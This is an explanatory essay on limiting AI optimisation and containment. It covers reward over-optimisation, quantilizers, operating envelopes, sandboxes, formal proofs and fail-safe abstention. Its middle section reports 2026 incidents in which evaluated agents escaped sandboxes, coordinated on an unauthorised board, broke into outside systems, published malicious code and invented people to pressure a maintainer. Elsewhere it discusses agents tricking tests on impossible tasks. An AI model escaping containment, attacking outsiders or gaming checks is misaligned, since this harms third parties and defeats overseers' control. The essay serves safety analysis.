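If the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can cut the penalty almost to zero by cheating less often but on a larger scale. This doesn't work with a light-tailed reward, because the penalty stays about the same however the model arranges its cheating. If the true value is light-tailed and errors make the reward heavy-tailed, the models that cheat this way get huge rewards but are no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is instead light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, loosening the penalty raises the best model's true value without limit.

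The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under the standard penalty, the reward and the divergence would both keep growing. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed level. A model that is already cheating on a few answers can then raise its average reward by making those cheats more extreme, and it loses little reward if its other answers get worse.

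### Testing real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and one with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards mostly followed a distribution close to normal, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The team also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Giving the best sequence they found as the answer 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A model could have reached the same divergence by keeping only the best of every 600,000 or so ordinary answers.

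This is reassuring about two fairly small models. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a later reward model might have heavier tails.

The result does not explain an early measurement of over-optimisation. In a 2022 paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as the KL divergence grows, true performance eventually falls even while the proxy reward rises. Light-tailed errors unrelated to true value should not cause this. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are related to true value, and they give an example of how much this can matter. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes errors on mediocre ones, and that these errors average zero and have light tails. If the errors spread more widely than the true values, the highest rewards go to mediocre answers, and selecting ever more strictly for reward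 eventually returns the average true value to where it started. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### When further optimisation does harm

Optimising a faulty proxy can be worse than useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens to a goal when someone keeps only the options with the best measured scores and gradually becomes more selective. In one case, the goal lies between fixed limits and the measurement error follows a power law, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. As selection tightens, the average value of the goal first rises, then falls sharply to where it would have been without any selection. During the fall, higher scores go with worse results.

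How selective one can safely be depends on the correlation between score and goal, and far more on the shape of the errors. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the options than

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about half of the options. With 0.99 it means keeping 14%, and to select the top 1% safely the correlation would have to be 0.99995. If the errors follow a normal curve, their corresponding formula for a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion. A developer who knows only that a score correlates well with what people want therefore knows very little about how far to push it.

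El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it shows them. The designers' measure underestimated this effect, but across 100,000 candidate systems it still had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The candidate that scored highest on the measure gave users a satisfaction of 986, while the best candidate gave them 56,539. The model is deliberately simple, and they do not present it as evidence about real platforms. It does show how, when a system changes its users, a measure that correlates well with their satisfaction overall can be useless for choosing among the highest-scoring candidates.

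These results mostly assume that errors are unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. When goal and error both follow normal curves and the goal varies more than the error, strict selection keeps improving the goal even if the two are related. With a heavy-tailed error, they constructed a case in which strict selection drives the goal towards its minimum:

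$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $M$ the measured score, $m$ the score required and $\eta$ the smallest possible error. A larger $b$ means a lighter tail. When $m$ is ten times $\eta$, the formula gives 1/100 for $b = 3$ and 1/1,000 for $b = 4$, so the lighter tail does more damage. This is because large errors in the example occur mainly where the goal is low, and with a lighter tail an error of a given size is a stronger sign of a poor result. A developer who measured only the tails of the errors would wrongly conclude that the lighter tail was safer.

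*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from such results that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. It considers harmful over-optimisation a plausible default for these systems. It says nobody can calculate the point at which further training becomes harmful, because that would require an exact description of what people want. It suggests stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or using models too small to be optimised beyond a certain point.

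There is a stronger case for caution than for that default. The formal results concern particular distributions, and not knowing which one applies does not make the worst one likely. The proposed limit is also not given as a number, so a company could not tell whether it had stopped early enough. Developers can find the turning point to some extent by periodically asking people to judge the model's answers afresh, and stopping when those judgements no longer improve along with the reward. This works for faults that people can see, but would miss an answer that is persuasive and wrong.

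### Better limiters

A stricter penalty would charge for the increase in probability itself instead of its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence does this. It is the average factor by which the new model makes its answers likelier, minus one. For the answer that went from one in a billion to one in a thousand, it is about 1,000, compared with a KL divergence of 0.013. There is also a standard inequality for any error $X$ with a finite variance:

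$$\mathbb{E}_P[X] - \mathbb{E}_Q[X] \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(P\|Q)\;\mathrm{Var}_Q(X)}$$

If the chi-squared divergence is small, the average error cannot have grown much, even if the error distribution has a heavy tail. But penalising this divergence also discourages excellent answers that are rare.

Another problem is that a small change in actions can have large consequences. A driver on a cliff road can go over the edge by turning the wheel only slightly more than usual. Kwa and colleagues cite a proposal by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) to penalise changes in the situations a system brings about, instead of in its actions. This is closer to what people care about, although the heavy-tail theorem also applies when KL divergence is measured over situations.

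Developers can also put a ceiling on the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart in its strict form. Researchers who train systems on Atari games routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But limits on reward can distort the goal. With tight enough limits, an agent that trades shares would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

A ceiling also doesn't prevent ordinary cheating. Many programming tasks have a reward of 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model solves such a task honestly in 5% of attempts and tricks the tests in 0.1%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.051$ would keep exactly these successful attempts, about 2% of which are cheating. Unlimited training might settle on either method, and the trick has an advantage if it is more reliable than honest work. On a task too hard for the model to solve honestly, however,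 every successful attempt is a trick, so the quantilizer would select for tricks too. Limiters of this kind work better alongside methods that change what training rewards, such as MONA, than as replacements for them.

### Would a limited system lose to an unlimited one?

A company that limits its AI system may fall behind one that does not. How far behind depends on the task, and again on the shape of the tail. Suppose the score is accurate, so the only question is how much value a quantilizer gives up. The table shows the average value of the top fraction for two kinds of task. In the first, value follows a normal curve and is measured in standard deviations above the average. In the second, value follows a power law, where the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^2$ and the overall average is 2.

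| Fraction kept | Normal curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 200 |

Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.01% weakens the safety bound a hundredfold. This makes the system modestly more valuable on the first kind of task, which might include answering customers' questions or translating contracts, but ten times as valuable on the second, which might include investing or inventing drugs. So the pressure to remove the limit is greatest where a few results are worth far more than all the others.

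A defender of limits can reply that unlimited systems often do better only on the proxy measure. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, the top-scoring system delivered less than 2% of the satisfaction that users could have had, so a cautious rival would have served them much better. That helps the cautious company if users notice and switch. If the company's income depends on the measured score, as it does when advertisers pay for attention, the unlimited system may earn more while leaving its users worse off. The safety tax that Dung and Mai describe would then be real, even though society as a whole would benefit from the limits.

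Limiting optimisation is harder to justify in direct contests. A system that defends a computer network only needs to be good enough against the attackers it meets, but an attacker who accepts no limit can search for longer and try stranger methods. Even a small disadvantage in each round could make the defender lose most of them. One response is to limit systems only where success does not depend on beating an opponent. According to MIRI, Taylor also described a "targeted-impact" version, which limits a system's effects only within a restricted domain and so may give up less of the benefit of maximising.

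Quantilizing also partly answers the worry that a limited system would build an unlimited one. A satisficer can meet its target by handing the job to a maximiser, but a quantilizer will rarely do this if its base distribution gives the action a very low probability, however well the maximiser would score. But the base distribution might imitate engineers at AI companies, whose job is to build powerful optimisers. If 1% of their actions amount to training a stronger optimiser for the task, those actions may well score highest. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would then always choose one of them, and the limit on its own behaviour would not apply to the system it had built.

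## Can an AI system be held inside an operating envelope?

Quantilizers and KL penalties change how a system chooses its actions. Engineers more often leave that process unchanged and limit which of the chosen actions can take effect. They call the range of conditions and actions within which a system may run its operating envelope. The flight computers on an Airbus A320 enforce one. In normal flight, they prevent any pilot, whether skilled, confused or malicious, from stalling the aircraft, banking it beyond 67 degrees or making the wings carry more than 2.5 times its weight.

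This arrangement, called flight-envelope protection, depends on the aircraft's instruments. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, a larger Airbus, over the Atlantic. Without reliable speed readings, the computers disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the sea.

Makers of automated vehicles limit the conditions a vehicle drives in as well as its actions. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built for, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. Ideally, the vehicle detects whether it is inside its domain and does not drive if it is outside. But a detector that relies on machine learning also makes errors, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out. To use invented figures, if a car spends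 1% of its driving time outside its domain and the detector misses 5% of that time, then over 500 hours of driving a year the car would spend about 15 minutes in conditions it was not built for, without warning.

### Taking over in time

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex, a design for machines whose best controller is too complicated to check. The complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, thoroughly checked controller stands by. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can still recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's. The design is appealing for AI because safety would depend on the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex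 controller could be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

The takeover has to come well before the danger itself. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 m/s² needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If a wall is 39 metres ahead, the car has not hit anything, but it is already too late. If the takeover takes half a second, the car covers another 10 metres first, so the monitor has to act at 50 metres. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², it has to act at about 77.

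Control engineers express the same idea with a barrier function, $h(x)$, which is positive while the machine can still be kept safe and zero at the edge of that region. They allow a control action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that the designer picks. The closer the machine gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so $h$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$ and never becomes negative. For the car, $h$ is the spare distance, $d - v^2/2a$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. The condition then requires braking of at least $a(1 - \gamma h / v)$. At 20 m/s, with $\gamma$ set to 0.5 per second:

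| Distance to the wall | Spare distance | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | none |
| 60 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |

Unlike a Simplex switch, this kind of filter keeps using the complex controller's commands, changing them only when they would violate the condition, and then as little as possible.

An optimiser reaches the limit set by either device more often than a person does. Suppose a Simplex monitor takes over at exactly 40 metres, but the brakes turn out to slow the car at only 4 m/s². Most human drivers would slow down long before that point and never discover the error. A controller rewarded for short journey times has no reason to slow down early, so it arrives at the 40-metre mark at full speed every time, and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s. An envelope around an optimiser therefore needs a more accurate model of the machine, or a larger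 reserve, than the same envelope around a person.

### What an agent on the internet lacks

Engineers can keep the car safe because its sensors measure its state, which is just distance and speed. They also have a model of the dynamics (the braking formula), a definition of "unsafe" (touching the wall) and a fallback they trust (the brakes). They have much less of this for an AI agent working on the open internet.

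An AI agent's operators can record the commands it gives and the data it sends, so they know part of the state. The rest is on other people's computers and in their heads. The operators also have almost no model of the dynamics. No formula predicts what will happen after an agent publishes a program or writes to a stranger, since that depends on who runs the program or reads the message. The National Academies call such settings open worlds, where a system will meet new things even inside its intended domain. Detecting new things is also unreliable, because a neural network tends to learn only the features that its training required, and something new that differs only in other features will look familiar to it.

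Writing the specification may be the hardest part. "Do not break into anyone's computer" is clear enough to a person, but a monitor cannot tell from the commands whether the rule is being broken, because the same command can be legitimate on a practice machine and criminal on a company's server. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, found that it is generally not feasible to formally specify what a learned model should do, because the model picks up its task from examples. Four years later the National Academies still considered it unclear how to specify that an image contains a car. It is surely harder to specify that a message deceives its reader.

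An operator can usually fall back on refusing the agent's next action or stopping the agent altogether. Whether stopping is harmless depends on what the agent is doing at the time.

### Sandboxes and least privilege

Software engineers avoid much of this by limiting what a program has permission to do, instead of trying to predict what will follow. A sandbox is a computing environment in which a program can run without reaching anything outside. The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that adds up invoices needs only to read one folder, so a careful designer removes its ability to delete files, send email or open web pages.

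An AI agent can be restricted to a list of permitted actions. The list serves as both the state and the specification, and the fallback is to refuse any action not on it. If sending email is not on the list, nobody has to foresee why the agent might try to send it. The list also avoids the main weakness of forbidding bad actions one at a time, which is that the designer may not think of them all.

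A permission allows an operation whatever its purpose, so an agent allowed to write to customers can send them an honest reminder or a fraudulent one. Programs also act on each other's behalf, so an agent's real permissions include whatever more privileged programs will do at its request. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A short list of direct permissions can hide many indirect ones, and someone has to trace them all. Removing any permission also makes the agent less useful, so designers seldom remove them all.

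### Three boundaries that failed

In July 2026 three organisations discovered that AI agents they were testing had acted against outsiders. The tests measured hacking skill, and all three had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. This made the boundary around the agents more important than usual, and it failed in a different way each time.

OpenAI believed its agents were contained. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that they ran in sandboxes without internet access, apart from an internal service for installing software, and that agents working on separate tasks were supposed to be isolated from each other. But they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they downloaded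 four private collections of Hugging Face's code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

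The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the answers they needed, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them, and they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. Because the agents were trying to pass a check that didn't exist, better protection of the real answers might not have stopped them.

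OpenAI has since restricted outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations. Its riskiest workloads have no direct or indirect access to the live internet and run behind two independent layers of network controls. It also requires automatic monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Responders to the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible.

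Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection had been open from the start because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of those runs, a model had gained access to the real systems of one of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

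Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate is a poor measure of the harm. In one run, a model published a malicious program on a public site, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. That model had considered whether the internet was real and convinced itself that it was not. An older model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three isolated cases.

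The company said it would monitor its tests continuously and vet outside testers more rigorously. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. AISI's sandbox protected the institute's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it too. It had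 assumed they would use it to download tools, and had not told them to leave other people alone.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. In some runs, a configuration error made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and is now adding detailed network controls and live monitoring to these tests. It will also require a justification each time a test uses internet access.

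### Poor engineering, or a search that finds gaps?

These events can be read as failures of ordinary engineering. That reading fits the software security specialist Gary McGraw's decades-long argument that security has to be built into a system from the start instead of added later. There is plenty of evidence for it. Anthropic's models used basic techniques on targets with weak passwords, over a connection that a routine check would have found. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

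The other reading is that a capable enough search will find a gap in almost any boundary. Bruce Schneier, another security specialist, calls the conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The best evidence comes from the days before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws. On 5 and 6 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the internal service, OpenAI blocked the escape routes it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found a new way out. Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy predicts this pattern. The impossible tasks added to the problem because they left no permitted action that could compete with the forbidden ones.

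The number of agents also made a breach more likely. METR's researchers say OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 86%. Once the agents could exchange messages, they could all use a gap that one of them had found. Something similar happened on a small scale at AISI, where later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

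The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because whether engineering is adequate depends on the system it has to contain. AISI says that open internet access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved. In the Anthropic and AISI cases, better conventional engineering would probably have prevented most of the harm. OpenAI's case is less clear. The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment already knowing what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

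OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during such a test. That is a large effect for an easy measure, but if it had applied evenly to the 700 or so agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and one can be enough to find a gap.

Anthropic originally judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their aims match what people want. It later concluded that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment of this severity, and it has added a deliberately misconfigured test with no permitted solution. This undercuts the idea that operators can repair the containment and then trust the models inside it.

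### Proving that the envelope holds

A proof might show that a boundary has no gaps, even if testing cannot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors including Bengio and Russell, proposes giving AI systems the kind of guarantee that a barrier function gives the car. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of a blackout stays below one in a million.

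Requiring an AI system to prove that its plans are safe is attractive mainly because nobody needs to understand the system itself. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted system could write both the plan and the proof, and a small, trusted program could check the proof. Even if the system were good at finding harmful plans, it could not run them without a valid proof of safety.

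The search would then favour plans whose harm the world model underestimates, because of the optimizer's curse. As with Hansson's unsinkable ship, proving that a risk is tiny offers little assurance if there is a 1% chance that the model or the specification is wrong.

Computer security already has an example of a correct proof that did not cover a later-discovered flaw. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a mathematical proof that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The project took about 20 person-years. The proof assumes that the processor works as described. In 2018 other researchers announced that common processors could leak data between programs through tiny differences in timing, which the proof did not cover.

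Critics doubt that the approach can go much beyond software. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that nobody can model the physical world precisely enough, or measure its starting state well enough, to prove strong claims about it. No model comes close to predicting what a new molecule will do in a human body with the precision a proof needs. Supporters reply that a world model can be conservative instead of precise if it covers a range of possible worlds, just as an engineer might assume the worst plausible brakes. This works while the range is narrow. But if an agent deals with strangers online, the range has to include everything they might do, which leaves almost no action that anyone could prove safe.

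Progress has mostly been on narrower problems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme that Dalrymple designed. Its intended uses include power grids and supply chains, which have measurable states and equations that engineers trust. Bengio's Scientist AI would also check an agent's actions, but it would estimate the chance of harm rather than prove a limit on it. The National Academies found that existing methods can prove only very restricted properties of large neural networks and do not scale, so engineers rely on tests. After the breaches, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI announced network controls, monitoring, training and better tests, but no proofs.

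Proofs may be more useful for the software that contains an AI agent than for the agent itself. "No data leaves this machine except to these five addresses" is a specification that a computer can check, and the software that enforces it can be small. Such a proof might have found the gaps at OpenAI if it covered every service the agents could reach. It would not have protected the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive, because that agent was allowed to use the internet.

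## Is there a safe state for an AI system to fail into?

When a system reaches its operating limits, the usual fallback is to stop it. Stopping makes a machine safe only if the trigger still works during the fault and the stopped state is harmless. Railways have met both conditions since George Westinghouse's automatic air brake of 1872. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the train breaks in two, the pressure drops, and air stored in each carriage applies the brakes to both halves. The stopped train is harmless as long as the signals keep other trains away.

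An aircraft is only safe on the ground, so after a failure it has to keep working until it gets there. Engineers call this degraded operation. A twin-engined airliner that loses an engine flies on, lower and slower, to the nearest suitable airport, and regulators have approved some models for routes that take them up to five and a half hours from one. The right response can change from one second to the next. Before each take-off, pilots calculate a decision speed. They brake if an engine fails below that speed, but above it they take off on the remaining engine because they no longer have enough runway to stop.

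For automated vehicles, Mohseni and colleagues propose a monitor that detects the software's errors and a plan for degraded operation, such as warning the driver to take over. The monitor has to work quickly. One method they cite estimates a steering network's uncertainty by running the network 128 times with random variations. If each run took a hundredth of a second and they ran one after another, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover about 26 metres before the estimate was ready.

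### Declining to answer

The simplest fail-safe for an AI model is to give no answer. Researchers call this the reject option, and a person usually handles the rejected case instead. The rule for when to use it goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs 0.1 for the person's time. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $1-p$ on average, so the model should answer only if

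$$1 - p < 0.1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.9$$

Suppose a hospital's model answers with 99% confidence in 900 cases and 60% confidence in another 100, and its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose also that each error counts as 1 unit of loss, and the staff time for each declined case counts as 0.1. If the model answers every case, it makes about 49 errors, for a total loss of 49. If it declines the 100 doubtful cases, it makes about 9 errors and the staff time adds 10, for a total loss of 19.

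This works only if the 99% is genuine. Many classifiers draw a boundary between two classes and calculate their confidence from a case's distance $d$ from it, for example as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

At a distance of 2 from the boundary, the model's confidence is 88%, and at 10 it is 99.995%. Suppose every patient in the training data was within 3 units of the boundary, and a new patient with a very unusual combination of symptoms is at 10. The model's prediction for this patient will have almost 100% confidence but the least support from the training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that where training examples are sparse, the boundary may reflect only the model's built-in assumptions, so distance from it means little. They recommend always sending rare combinations to a person. That requires a second trigger to detect rare cases, and such detectors also make mistakes.

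### Why language models guess

Language models often give confident false answers when they could answer "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) partly blame the tests that developers try to do well on. If a test marks answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" scores zero, while any guess that could be right scores more on average, even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 times. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave only partial credit.

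They suggest stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

With a threshold of 90%, an error costs 9 points. This is the same rule as the hospital's, in different units.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, includes an experiment with 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. With instructions to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than o4-mini, so less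 knowledge does not explain its lower score in the first comparison.

The researchers also tried a simple fail-safe on four stronger models. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also reduced right answers from 71% to 61%, so a company that advertises accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out. The remaining 9% were mostly errors that the model made consistently, which this kind of check can't detect. Without the check, when the instructions set a threshold of 75% or 90%, all four models scored below zero, which is the score for always answering "I don't know".

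Newer models do better, though unevenly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions released in October 2026, measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not answer correctly. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version eleven months earlier, 51% was among the lowest, although the questions have changed since. But a model can also get a low rate by declining to answer many questions. Argon's overall score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was outside the top three, which implies that it answered less than half the questions correctly.

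Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% right, but its overall score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, 54, with about 59% right and 5% wrong. With a penalty of 9 points per error instead of 1, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable about −130. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm an error would do, so a hospital and a quiz team would reasonably choose differently.

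A more capable model is not necessarily better at abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. *EARS* (2026) reports that on AbstentionBench, a broad set of tests, even strong reasoning models frequently answered when they should have abstained. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that training for reasoning can make this worse. Its own experiments gave models questions about preferences that the supplied information could not settle. The models made unstated assumptions, for instance by completing a partial list in alphabetical order. Offering "uncertain" as an option solved the problem in only some settings, which suggests that the models sometimes failed to recognize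 that there was no answer.

The argument about guessing applies even more strongly to agents. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, gives an agent zero whether it admits that a repair is too difficult or submits one that does not work. An agent that stops at an impossible task, such as those in OpenAI's tests of July 2026, is certain to score zero, while one that tricks the scoring program might earn full marks. Giving some credit for stopping would reduce the incentive to cheat, but too much credit would teach agents to give up on difficult work.

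### When stopping does harm

An automated vehicle's fail-safe can cause harm when it has to select a place to stop. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

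Cruise told the US road safety regulator in its recall report that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another. Here it was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software had lost track of the pedestrian. Westinghouse's brake works without that kind of information, but a system that has to work out which state is safe can get it wrong for the same reason that it needs a fail-safe.

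Stopping can also cause trouble. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask the company's remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening.

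A small overload is enough to cause this. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. Hundreds of stopped cars are more than a nuisance, because they can block buses and fire engines. The reject rule's penalty of 0.1 for declining depends on someone being free to take the case, and it can rise sharply when one event makes many systems decline at once. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is a move from stopping towards what engineers call degraded operation. It avoids the queue but leaves more decisions to the car.

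### Halfway through a payment

A half-finished task may be an AI agent's equivalent of a dark junction. As an opinion article in Gulf News points out, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. Staff would have to find out whether the payment was pending, complete or still possible to stop. Stopping an agent that is changing customer records also doesn't correct the changes it has already made.

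Database engineers have dealt with a simple version of this problem for decades. Suppose a program moves $500 between two accounts by subtracting it from one and then adding it to the other. If the program stops between the two steps, $500 disappears from the books. Databases group such steps into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the program crashes halfway, the database uses a log to undo the first step, so a program that changes only one database can safely stop at any time.

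This becomes harder when the accounts are at different banks. In the standard method, two-phase commit, a coordinating program first has each database prepare the change and confirm that it will make the change if instructed. Once all the databases have confirmed, the coordinator instructs them to proceed. If the coordinator fails between these two stages, a database that has confirmed can neither complete the change nor safely cancel it, so it must keep the records locked until the coordinator recovers. Stopping at the wrong moment can therefore leave other parts of a system stuck, even when the system was designed to fail in an orderly way.

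Designers of AI agents can borrow several of these techniques:

| Technique | How it works | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | The agent moves files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them | Nobody can make a recipient forget an email |
| Checkpoints | The operator restores a saved copy of the system | Restoring it erases other people's later work, and payments already sent stay sent |
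| Staged commitment | The agent prepares payments, and a separate step releases them | Each release has to wait for a check, and the check may miss something |
| Hand-over | A person takes control | The person needs time and has to understand the situation |

Restoring a checkpoint can create new errors. Suppose an agent saves its state at 12:00, pays a supplier at 12:05 and crashes at 12:10. When it restarts from the 12:00 copy, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. Engineers prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank ignores a repeat, but this works only with outside services that check the number.

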